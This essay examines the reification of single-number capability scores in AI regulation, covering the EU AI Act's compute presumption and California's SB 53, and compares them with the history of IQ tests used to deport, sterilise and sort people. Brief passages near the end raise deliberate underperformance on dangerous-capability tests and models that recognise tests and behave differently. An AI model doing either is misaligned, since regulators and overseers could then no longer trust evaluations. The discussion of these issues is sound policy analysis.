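# Reifying single-number capability scores in AI regulation

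## Numeric triggers in AI rules and the error of reification

A numeric trigger is a condition in a law that brings duties into force once a measured quantity passes a set value. Income tax bands work this way, and since 2023 so have most of the rules that governments write for the most capable artificial intelligence models. In a well-known example from the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission infers what a model can do from the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Under *Article 51* of the consolidated text, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of computer arithmetic, such as a single multiplication.

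In such a rule, the *construct* is the property that the measurement is meant to capture but that nobody can observe directly. Here it is high-impact capabilities, which the legislators explain in Recital 111 of the Act's preamble as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legislators chose the number of operations as a *proxy*, a quantity that can be measured in its place. One model's count, say 3 × 10^25, is its *score*, and the *cutoff* is 10^25. The *trigger* is the whole condition, "more than 10^25 operations". A company whose model meets it must notify the Commission within two weeks and accept heavier duties on risk.

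Capability is itself a stand-in, since legislators are ultimately concerned with harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with several nested proxies easily drift from their purpose.

### Three quantities that rules use

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. The EU counts the initial training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), sets a cutoff of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Compute is an input, like the hours a student spends revising. It becomes a capability score only when a rule uses it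 as one. If a ministry made companies report every training run above 10^26 operations so that it could forecast electricity demand, it would be using the same count without implying anything about ability.

A *composite benchmark score* is one number computed from a model's results on several tests, called benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares it to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad ability that is useful across many tasks. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, and it cautions that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". In May 2024, California's senate passed a version of a bill, SB 1047, that used a similar measure. It covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Legislators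 later replaced that clause with a minimum training cost, as *Legal Considerations* recounts, and the governor vetoed the bill.

A *capability level* is a named category, such as "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that a developer or regulator assigns to a model based on tests and judgement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that in all three, reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security and deployment controls. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but SB 53 gives them legal weight. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and must then comply with its own document, so the state enforces thresholds that the company set. A level loses information just as a single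 number does, because two models labelled "High" may have received that label for quite different abilities.

### What reification means

The idea comes from Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981, revised 1996), a history of attempts to rank people by measured intelligence. Gould, a palaeontologist, defined reification as "our tendency to convert abstract concepts into entities". For example, people differ in many mental abilities, which we group under the word "intelligence" for convenience. A psychologist then designs a test that yields one number, and teachers and judges come to treat that number as the amount of a single thing in each person's head. Gould's main target was the general factor, or g, which summarises the positive correlations among different mental tests. Many psychometricians reject his account of g, but his definition of reification is useful even if they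 are right. To reify a constructed measurement is to treat it as a real, single quantity that the subject possesses. A regulator would do this by reading 150 on Epoch's index as the amount of capability inside GPT-5, or by taking 10^25 operations as the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

Two weaker complaints about scores often travel under the same name, and they call for different repairs.

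A capability score is a noisy measure. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1 has an index score of 142.67, with a 90% confidence interval from 140.92 to 143.72. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.63, with an interval from 142.62 to 147.29. The intervals overlap, so the order of the two models is not certain. More test results would narrow the intervals, and a carefully written rule can allow for the remaining uncertainty.

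The other complaint is that a measure is a poor proxy, and the remedy is a better proxy or several. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, acknowledges this weakness in its own scores. It explains that a benchmark result depends heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the computing power testers allow the model while it answers, and that companies often deploy the same model under different conditions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the point to regulation, arguing that a system may win approval on a test that no longer distinguishes between models, or that its designers built strategically, and have capabilities quite different from those the result implies.

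A score can mislead even when neither complaint applies. Imagine an index that has no measurement error and perfectly predicts a model's average performance. Two models score 150, but one is equally good at everything, while the other is mediocre at most tasks and superb at finding software vulnerabilities. An official who takes 150 to be *how capable the model is* will ask for the same safeguards for both. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low on its general index while being very capable in their own field. A critic could fairly call the index a poor proxy for hacking skill, but an official who has reified it assumes there is only one capability to measure, and so never asks what the index is a proxy for.

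A general capability may still exist. If models' results on different tests rise and fall together, a single number may summarise them well, and researchers can check how well. Reification is the error of assuming that a general capability exists because there is a score for it.

Using a number does not by itself reify it. A customs officer can open every suitcase above thirty kilos without believing that weight and contraband are the same thing. The EU's legislators were similarly careful in Recital 111, where they called compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", tied that judgement to the state of the art when the Act came into force, described the threshold as an initial one, and asked for benchmarks and other indicators to supplement it. When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, it uses the criteria in *Annex XIII* (as reproduced by Springlex),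 which include training compute, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the quality or size of the training data.

Such hedges tend to get lost when the rules are restated. *Legal Considerations* reports the EU's presumption correctly, but in the next paragraph says that the Act *defines* high-impact capabilities to include any model above 10^25 operations. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, write that the Act classifies such models as posing systemic risk and do not mention that a company may argue otherwise. Both are surely shorthand by people who know the law well, but a busy official or journalist is more likely to read the shorthand than the recital.

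### Screen, presumption and verdict

The damage a reified score can do depends on its legal effect. A score can serve as a *screen*, which prompts a closer look; as a *presumption*, which stands unless someone rebuts it; or as a *verdict*, which settles the matter.

Koessler and colleagues propose using training compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models for further scrutiny and some precautionary measures. They regard compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that developers can measure and forecast early. They want capability thresholds, which track risk more closely, to be the main trigger for additional safeguards. Flagging a harmless model mostly leads to a review that finds nothing, but missing a dangerous one is worse because nobody then examines it.

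The EU's rule presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, the company may submit arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. The company bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission rejects its arguments as insufficiently substantiated. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

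California's SB 53 treats training compute as conclusive. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model, one that is broadly trained and adaptable, trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statute gives developers no procedure for showing that a model is less capable than the count suggests, and a very capable model below the threshold falls outside the definition, however dangerous it is. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, worked the same way for general-purpose models. Until the Department of Commerce wrote a fuller definition, the count alone decided whether a company had to report.

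Finality and reification are separate matters, so a verdict is not always the most reified use of a number, nor a screen the least. California's threshold decides which developers the law covers. It attributes no particular ability to a model, and the statute leaves the assessment of dangerous capabilities to a later step, which the large developers must carry out. A legislator can vote for that arrangement without believing that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations differs in kind from one trained with 0.9 × 10^26. The EU's rule is less final but reifies the number more, because it infers a model's ability from an operation count. The worst combination is a number treated as both a description of the subject and the final decision. Florida's courts used IQ scores this way. They treated a score above 70 as conclusive proof that a prisoner had no intellectual disability and could face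 execution, until the US Supreme Court ruled against the practice in *Hall v. Florida* (2014).

### Why regulators want numbers

Legislators have good reasons for rarely relying on case-by-case judgment alone, even if scores are so easy to misread that a regulator might do better to judge each model individually.

Predictability is the most practical of them. Companies plan large training runs well ahead and allocate the computing power at the start, as the EU's *Recital 112* notes (in Mishcon de Reya's copy), so a developer can know before training begins whether its model will cross the line. It cannot know in advance how the model will do on a test of chemistry or hacking. SB 53 likewise requires California's Department of Technology, when it advises the legislature each year on updating the definitions, to favour ones that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify.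 *Legal Considerations* points out that vague rules can leave companies unsure whether a law covers them, so they may overcomply out of caution, or undercomply by accident and be penalised.

Under a numeric trigger, two developers with the same compute count also have the same duties, even if one has better lawyers or a warmer relationship with the regulator. Counting compute takes far less work than seriously evaluating what a model can do, though it still takes some. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies* sets out two ways of estimating training compute, one from the hardware and one from the number of parameters, and discusses the difficulty of verifying what companies declare and detecting what they leave out.

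These attractions hold even for people who doubt that the proxy will last. Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company would start with the operation count, even though it expects that dangerous models may come to need less compute and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

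The remaining reason is political. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued 2020) that officials turn to strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement. He found the usual explanation for why governments and businesses quantify so much, that numbers worked well in physics, inadequate. A number limits what an official can do for friends or to enemies, and it gives a weak agency something to point to when a powerful company objects. Professionals whose standing is secure tend to resist such rules. *Book review* (2024), on the blog Surfing Complexity, quotes Porter on nineteenth-century British actuaries who told a parliamentary committee that "a sound company depends on judgment and discretion". They feared that uniform rules of calculation from the state would produce "uniform errors".

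Regulators of AI are in the position that Porter describes. Their offices are new, and the companies they oversee know far more about the models than they do. This makes a fixed number attractive, but also makes it hard for an official to set the number aside when it gives a silly answer. The actuaries were partly right about uniform errors, but they were also defending their own freedom from supervision, and an AI company that asks for case-by-case judgement may be doing the same. Porter said in an interview, Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, that it is "quite possible to allow rules to be tempered by professional discretion". The EU's rebuttable presumption is one attempt to do this.

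Fixing a number makes a rule predictable, but it creates two further problems. *Gaming* means changing a score without a matching change in the construct, as when a developer tunes a model to the benchmarks that evaluators use, or arranging one's affairs to fall on the better side of a cutoff. *Lock-in* means that a number stays in rules and institutions after the reasons for it have weakened. 10^26 may be an early case. Maldonado recounts in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had reached this figure when it appeared in the 2023 executive order. The order is no longer in force, but the figure is now in the laws of California, New York and Illinois and in a draft federal bill.

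## How intelligence scores became legal categories

Florida's use of a fixed IQ score in death-penalty cases was a late example of an older practice. The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first successful intelligence test in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. Within twenty-five years, American officials had used tests derived from it to help decide whom to deport, confine and sterilise. These uses developed through small administrative steps, most of which looked reasonable at the time.

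### From a school examination to a portable number

In 1904 the French education minister appointed a commission on pupils who could not keep up in ordinary classes. Binet, a member of the commission, and the physician Théodore Simon produced a test, which Mülberger (2020) describes in *Biographies of a Scientific Subject*. It had thirty short tasks, such as putting objects in order of weight, saying how a poppy and blood are alike, and drawing a design from memory.

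Binet and Simon set narrow limits on what a result on their scale meant. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905), they propose to study a child's condition "at the time and that only", and decline to predict whether the child will improve. They wanted examiners to combine the test with a medical examination and an assessment of school knowledge. They also denied that the scale measured intelligence in the strict sense, because it ranked children without measuring how much their judgement differed. For practical purposes, though, Binet and Simon thought this ranking was "equivalent to a measure".

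Their 1908 revision grouped the tasks by age, so that a child's result became a *mental age*. A nine-year-old who could do only the tasks for seven-year-olds had a mental age of seven, and a lag of two years was enough for the label "retarded". The standard was partly arbitrary. *The Mental Age Of Americans* (1922), by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, explains that Binet tried his tasks on about 200 Paris schoolchildren and assigned a task to an age if roughly 65 to 75 per cent of that age group could do it. A different percentage would have changed how many children counted as backward. Binet saw that people might misread the results. In 1909, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he attacked the view that a person's intelligence is "a fixed quantity" as "brutal pessimism".

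Henry Goddard, director of research at the Vineland Training School in New Jersey, brought Binet's test to the United States. In 1910 he proposed three classes of "feebleminded" adults based on mental age: "idiots" (up to two), "imbeciles" (three to seven) and "morons" (eight to twelve), a word he coined. Binet's result had described how far behind a child was on the day of the test. Goddard used it to classify kinds of people, and institutions and courts could treat his classes as diagnoses. His evidence that the test worked was mostly that it agreed with what his staff already thought. In a passage that Mülberger quotes, he wrote that the results came amazingly near to "what we feel to be the truth" about any child. The Vineland school later published an English translation of Binet and Simon's papers, *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916). Goddard held the copyright to the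 translation, which included the warnings he had largely disregarded.

A lag of two years is serious at five and minor at twelve, so in 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. A five-year-old with a mental age of three scores 0.6, and a twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten scores about 0.83. Heinemann (2023), in *Almost Forgotten Research Contexts*, reports that Stern thought a test at best gave a first orientation to a child about whom one knew nothing else. Stern also criticised New Jersey for making tests compulsory for every child who might be considered retarded. He used the score as a presumption that other evidence could override. When he helped to select pupils for higher schools around the end of the First World War, a teacher's observation of strong independent thinking could outweigh a poor result.

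Lewis Terman of Stanford University multiplied the quotient by 100 to produce the IQ, which he built into his own revision of the test, the Stanford-Binet of 1916. Terman promoted it as constant, whatever a child's age, schooling or surroundings, and the British psychologist Charles Spearman's general factor, g, provided a statistical defence of using a single figure. A clerk could now copy a number from a file and compare it with one from another school or state without knowing how the child had answered the questions. The scoring of those answers was often debatable. Heinemann notes that four-year-olds lost the mark if they answered "scream" when asked what to do if they were hungry, as did five-year-olds who laughingly picked the uglier of two pictures as the prettier.

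The US Army then showed that examiners could produce such numbers on a large scale. In 1917 Robert Yerkes, with the help of Terman and Goddard, prepared two group tests: Alpha, written in English, and Beta, which used pictures for men who did not speak English. Psychologists gave them to about 1.7 million recruits. In one Beta item, recruits had to spot that the rackets were missing from a picture of a tennis match, even if they had never seen tennis. The Army's reactions were mixed, according to Mülberger, but schools and businesses were soon buying tests.

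Some psychologists were careful about what the ratings meant. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring proposed a narrow definition of intelligence as what the tests test. He pointed out that some competent army surgeons, whose value nobody questioned, had scored low. He thought people objected to their ratings because someone had misled them into thinking that a rating "characterized their entire mental make-up". This is a fair description of reification by a member of the profession that produced the scores.

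### Lippmann's objections and Terman's reply

In 1921 Army psychologists reported that the average white draftee had a mental age of 13.08. Arnold-Forster shows in *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy* how quickly this figure entered politics. The white supremacist writer Lothrop Stoddard used the tests to argue for a racially pure "Neo-Aristocracy". Lippmann answered with six articles in *The New Republic* in late 1922.

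Stoddard had written that the mental age of the average American was about fourteen. Lippmann replied that he might as well have written that "the average mile was three quarters of a mile long", since the average adult has, by definition, average adult intelligence. Terman had set his standards by testing about 2,300 people, most of them children. The Army tested far more adults and found a lower average than those standards implied. Lippmann argued that the standards therefore needed correcting.

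Walter Lippmann's deeper objection was that nobody had defined what the tests were meant to measure. Length and weight are the same qualities in a soldier and in a heap of bricks, he wrote in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), and anyone can check a ruler against a standard foot. Testers have no such standard, so they guess which puzzles call for intelligence, try them on children and keep the ones that the right proportion of children can solve. They can then check only whether their results agree with those of other intelligence tests.

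In *The Abuse Of The Tests* (1922), Lippmann thought testing would probably improve how schools sorted pupils into classes. But if people came to treat a score as "a sort of last judgment on the child's capacity", he thought it would be better to sink the testers and their questionnaires in the Sargasso Sea. He feared that busy schools would grade a backward child and never look for the cause. The intelligence quotient made this more likely. *The Future For The Tests* (1922) argues that only a person's statistical position within a large group stays constant, and that testers mistook this for constant intelligence.

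Terman replied in December with *The Great Conspiracy* (1922), which is mostly sarcasm but contains some serious evidence. Lippmann had compared the spread of scores to the results of tossing coins. Terman pointed out that when psychologists tested large groups of children twice, sometimes years apart, the two sets of scores nearly always correlated above 0.80, where chance would give zero. Lippmann had also complained about the Army's time limits, and Terman cited a trial in which 510 men's scores with normal and double time correlated at 0.965. As for the average mental age, psychologists had worked out separate age standards for the Army tests by giving them to schoolchildren, and on every test the average draftee did worse than the average fourteen-year-old.

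Terman won the argument about chance, because the scores were consistent. But a consistent score may still measure the wrong thing, and he had much less to say about that. He agreed that the tests captured native ability "plus other things", with no final verdict on how much the other things counted. He also conceded that some psychologists wanted to rename the "Fourteen-Year" tests "Average Adult" tests, but said that this had no bearing on the soldiers' results. Yet the new name would have removed the alarming headline without changing any soldier's answers. Lippmann overreached too when he called the finding nonsense. Grown men had done worse than schoolchildren on the same questions, and the Army could learn something from that, perhaps about how long the men had been out of school.

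Terman agreed that the tests could be misused but said "they simply aren't", although officials at Ellis Island had already given him reason to doubt that.

### Where officials used the scores

Goddard sent several of his staff to Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour, for two and a half months in 1913. The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917) summarises the results. Government doctors first removed everyone they recognised as mentally defective, and Goddard's staff then removed the obviously intelligent. That left 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians, eight of them children whom Goddard excluded. The psychologists worked mostly through interpreters. They classed 25 of the thirty adults in one group, or 83 per cent, as feebleminded. The Survey attributes this figure to the Russians, but only the Jewish group had thirty adults. A Macmillan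 psychology textbook gives 80 per cent for the Hungarians, 79 per cent for the Italians and 87 per cent for the Russians.

Even Goddard found these numbers hard to believe. He kept only the questions that three-quarters of the immigrants had passed, rescored everyone on that easier scale and still classified about 40 per cent as feebleminded. He then suggested that the easier scale was too lenient. One question he had dropped asked people to define common objects, and 60 per cent had answered by naming a use, such as saying that a fork "is to eat with". He defended the result by arguing that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity". On one visit, an interpreter said that he could not have passed the test himself when he first came to America. According to *The Bilingual Is Not Two Monolinguals of Same Age*, Goddard recorded that his team convinced the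 interpreter "that the boy was defective".

Goddard did not claim to have found the rate of feeblemindedness among all immigrants, and no law required inspectors to use his scale, but his study seems to have affected their decisions. Deportations for feeblemindedness rose by about 350 per cent in 1913 and 570 per cent in 1914 compared with the previous five years. The Survey attributes the rise partly to the impression the experiment made on government doctors. This is Goddard's account, and other pressures on the doctors may have mattered more. When his school tried to trace fifty of the immigrants two years later, it found two and heard from three others, and all five were apparently doing well.

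Historians disagree about whether the tests also shaped the Immigration Act of 1924, which tied national quotas to the 1890 census and so cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Carl Brigham, a psychologist who had worked on the Army tests, argued in 1923 that the scores showed those immigrants were less intelligent. Gould (1981), in a passage reprinted as *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, wrote that speakers in Congress frequently cited the Army data. He thought that without the data and eugenic propaganda, Congress might never have considered such harsh quotas against particular nations.

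Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed the congressional record in 1983 and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Congress had taken almost no notice of intelligence testing and that most testers did not think their results supported such a law. A blogger at Econlib (2011), who had thought the sequence of events suspicious, found their article convincing. Their evidence is better than Gould's on what legislators cited, but it cannot show what legislators had absorbed from newspapers and popular books. Still, Congress had already passed a quota law in 1921, before Brigham's book appeared, so restriction did not depend on the tests. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930, writing that his study was "without foundation" and that psychologists had committed a "naming fallacy" by treating a test score as a measure of the faculty the test was named after.

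The use of scores in sterilisation is easier to document. In 1924 Virginia allowed state institutions to sterilise inmates with hereditary forms of insanity or feeblemindedness. Officials at the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded chose eighteen-year-old Carrie Buck as a test case. Her foster parents had her committed after she became pregnant, and she later said that their nephew had raped her. Harry Laughlin, a leading eugenicist who never met her, gave a sworn statement citing her mental age of nine on the Stanford-Binet, and her mother's of seven years and eleven months, as proof that both were mentally defective. Buck's daughter Vivian was too young for the test, so the court relied on a social worker, who thought the baby looked "not quite normal".

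The Supreme Court upheld the sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion mentions no test or mental age. It states as fact that Buck was feebleminded and concludes that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Under Goddard's scheme, a mental age of nine would have made Buck a moron, not an imbecile. Her daughter Vivian, the third generation, later made her school's honour roll. Mülberger writes that the ruling legalised sterilisation "on the basis of low IQ scores" and led to around 70,000 operations, but Virginia's law contained no cutoff. The harm came from using the score as evidence for a category, and once the court had accepted the category, nobody needed to look at the score again.

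By 1924, intelligence tests were helping to "decide the fate of thousands of human beings every year", according to the psychologist Fred Kuhlman, quoted in Facing History & Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*. Most of these decisions were about schooling. In England, a government committee under Will Spens accepted in 1938 that psychologists could predict a young child's eventual intellectual level fairly accurately, the prediction Binet had refused to make. After the Education Act of 1944, most local authorities used an examination at about eleven, usually including an intelligence test, to decide which children would attend academic grammar schools. The Act called only for schooling suited to children's ages, abilities and aptitudes. The pass mark depended on how many grammar places an area had, so a child could pass in one county with a score that would have failed in the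 next. Parents who could afford it also paid for coaching. Teachers and parents nevertheless spoke of children who had "passed" or "failed", as though the mark described the child.

California used IQ to place children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", usually with a cutoff of 75. In the late 1960s Black children were about 9 per cent of the state's pupils and 27 per cent of those in the special classes, which taught little of the ordinary curriculum. Six Black families in San Francisco sued. Black psychologists had retested their children, and all six scored above 75. The psychologists had taken more time to put the children at ease, reworded some questions and accepted sensible answers that were not in the manual.

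In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), Judge Robert Peckham barred California from using IQ tests to place Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded" without the court's approval. State rules required schools to weigh other evidence, such as a child's history and behaviour outside school, but Peckham found that the score dominated the decision anyway. A year later, in *PASE v. Hannon*, federal judge John Grady reached the opposite result in Chicago. He read through the test questions himself, thought only nine of them biased or suspect, and concluded that the schools' other checks made a wrong placement unlikely. The judges disagreed about both the tests and whether schools really used other evidence when placing children.

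### When a test corrects a biased judgement

Without a test, someone still has to decide which children get special teaching, and that person's judgment may be worse than the test. Binet and Simon complained in 1905 that doctors listened to the parents, barely looked at the child and began with a strong presumption that the child was deficient. Arnold-Forster notes that some Black scholars of the 1920s, including Horace Mann Bond, rejected claims of inherited inferiority but did not deny that intelligence could be measured, because the scores could also be used against racial hierarchies. After *Larry P.*, a group of Black parents in California sued for the right to have their children take an IQ test, and in 1992 Peckham lifted a later, broader version of his ban.

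The best evidence comes from Broward County, Florida. NBER's *Who Gets into Gifted and Talented Education Programs?* (2015) explains that until 2005 the district considered children for its gifted programme only if parents or teachers recommended them, and then chose among them using IQ scores and evaluations. In 2005 the district began giving every second-grade pupil a short non-verbal test, and high scorers went on to take a full IQ test with a psychologist. The district required an IQ of 130 from most children and 116 from those who came from poor families or were still learning English, the same thresholds it had used before the change.

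In *Can Universal Screening Increase the Representation of Low Income and Minority Students*, the economists David Card and Laura Giuliano (2015) compared the children whom the district placed before and after universal screening. The share of disadvantaged pupils in the programme rose by 180 per cent, with increases of 130 per cent for Hispanic pupils and 80 per cent for Black pupils. The standard had not changed, so many qualified children must have been left out before. Parents and teachers had been overlooking poor children, Black and Hispanic children, English learners and girls.

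The district suspended the screening in 2010 to save money, and Dynarski, in *Why Talented Black and Hispanic Students Can Go Undiscovered*, reports that the old disparities returned in full. An unrelated change in the schools is therefore unlikely to explain why they had shrunk. The study does not show that an IQ of 130 marks a real boundary between gifted children and others, and a related finding Dynarski describes suggests that it does not. Schools with too few gifted pupils to fill a class gave the spare seats to children who had not met the IQ cutoff but had high marks on the district's ordinary achievement test. The class led to large gains in reading and mathematics for these children, especially those who were Black or Hispanic.

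The test did the most good at the first stage, where it replaced informal opinion about who deserved a closer look. Testing everyone mattered as much as the test itself, because it let Broward find children whom its staff had missed. Goddard had instead tested people whom his staff had already picked out by eye.

### What carries over to AI models

Capability scores, like IQ scores, depend on how hard the examiner tries to get a good performance. The San Francisco children gained enough points to leave the category when different psychologists tested them in a different way. In AI testing, the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance are called *elicitation*. A regulator who reads a score without knowing how the model was elicited has the same problem as the clerk with the IQ file. The score can also change after a model is finished, because developers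 can make the model more capable by giving it better tools.

Capability scales are also relative, as mental age was. A score of 150 on Epoch AI's index shows where a model stands among other models and has no more meaning on its own than a mental age of fourteen. Officials also tend to rely on a number and neglect the evidence that should accompany it. California's schools did this although the rules required them to consider other evidence. The European Commission could do the same, despite its Annex XIII criteria, if the operation count is always the first figure presented and the easiest to defend.

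Binet warned that parents who wanted a free place in an institution might teach a child to feign mental weakness. An AI company has a similar motive to make its model underperform when a high score on a test of dangerous skills would bring stricter legal duties.

The comparison also fails because testers can copy a model and run the same examination thousands of times, varying the prompts and tools, and each copy can start with no memory of the last attempt. Children get tired and remember the questions, and Goddard lost track of nearly everyone he tried to follow up. A regulator with proper access therefore has less excuse for relying on a single result. Repetition has limits, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, and a new version may need testing from the beginning. Copying also makes mistakes more serious, because when a regulator misjudges a model, the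 company may already be running a great many identical copies of it.

Developers also partly choose their models' scores by deciding how much computing power to use, which skills to train and when to release the result. Carrie Buck had no comparable control over her mental age. It is therefore fairer to attach duties to a model's score than to a person's, since the company can anticipate the rule and prepare for it. But the score is also less trustworthy, because the company can use that control to avoid the rule.

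The largest difference is who is harmed by mistakes. Virginia's misjudgment of Buck harmed Buck, and California's errors harmed the children it placed in the wrong classes. If a regulator wrongly classifies a model as dangerous, the developer bears the cost of extra tests and paperwork, and users may wait longer for the product. If it wrongly classifies a model as safe, the public may be hurt. Doubt about a person's score was a reason not to act on it, but doubt about a model's score can be a reason to impose a modest duty and let the company contest it. That reasoning gets weaker as the duty gets heavier, particularly for a small developer that cannot afford to contest it.

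## Choosing the quantity: training compute

A regulator can avoid the problem of elicitation by not testing models. To decide which developers to regulate, the EU, three American states and South Korea instead count the arithmetic operations used in training. The count does not depend on an examiner's prompts, and a model cannot lower it by underperforming. But it measures an input, so someone still has to infer what the model can do.

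### Counting the operations

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the time they ran. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 chips to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a week. Real training is slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The estimate must therefore also be multiplied by the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, which is often around 40 per cent.

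The other way is to start from the model's design. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

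Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and less than half of California's.

Meta also reported using about 31 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100, which has a peak speed of roughly 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of peak, the hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16 per cent more than the other method's estimate. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission lets companies use either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent, which allows for a gap of this size.

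The calculation needs more care for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for any one token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24, operations, a third of the EU's threshold. An official who entered all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and mistakenly place the model well above the threshold.

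Regulators must also decide which operations to include. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only *pre-training*, the long initial run in which a model learns to predict text. They reasoned that later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew of. A year later, Heim co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) for the Commission's research service. It recommends counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the released model. It adds that its recommendations "would likely have been different" a year earlier, because companies had since begun to train models in new ways.

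### How the EU's presumption works

The EU uses training compute at two points, one of which is deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform competently, but gives no test for this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide an indicative criterion, under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

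The Commission chose 10^23 operations because developers use roughly that many to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the six-times rule. It had first proposed a lower figure, then dropped several small models from its reference examples because academic and non-profit groups had built them purely for research. The choice of reference group set the standard, as it did with Binet's Paris schoolchildren. The Commission took care to stop officials from treating the figure as the definition. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is above the threshold but not general-purpose, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it is broadly competent.

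The heavier duties begin at 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer should estimate its total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission, which can therefore learn of a model before it has been trained. If the estimate is below, the developer must track the total throughout the model's life. In the notification, the developer gives the count to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it arrived at that figure.

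The Commission expects a company that wants to rebut the presumption to submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and strongly advises it to add details of the model's design and data. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The company cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model still poses a risk even when safeguards control it. Submitting arguments does not suspend the company's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments and the facts later change substantially, the company must notify it again.

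A company contesting the presumption would usually argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. That standard rises as models improve, so a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations has a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2023. But the European Commission also intends to consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold when it judges the rebuttal. The compute count is then both the reason for the presumption and evidence against the company contesting it. If a developer wasted a lot of compute on a mediocre model, the Commission could cite that compute as a sign of the model's ability, and an official who had reified the count would not notice the problem.

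The European Commission can designate models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Besides compute, the Annex XIII criteria listed in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the Act, include the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". A "qualified alert" from a panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt a designation. A company can ask for reassessment six months after a designation, but the Commission's text of Article 52 requires new reasons that have arisen since.

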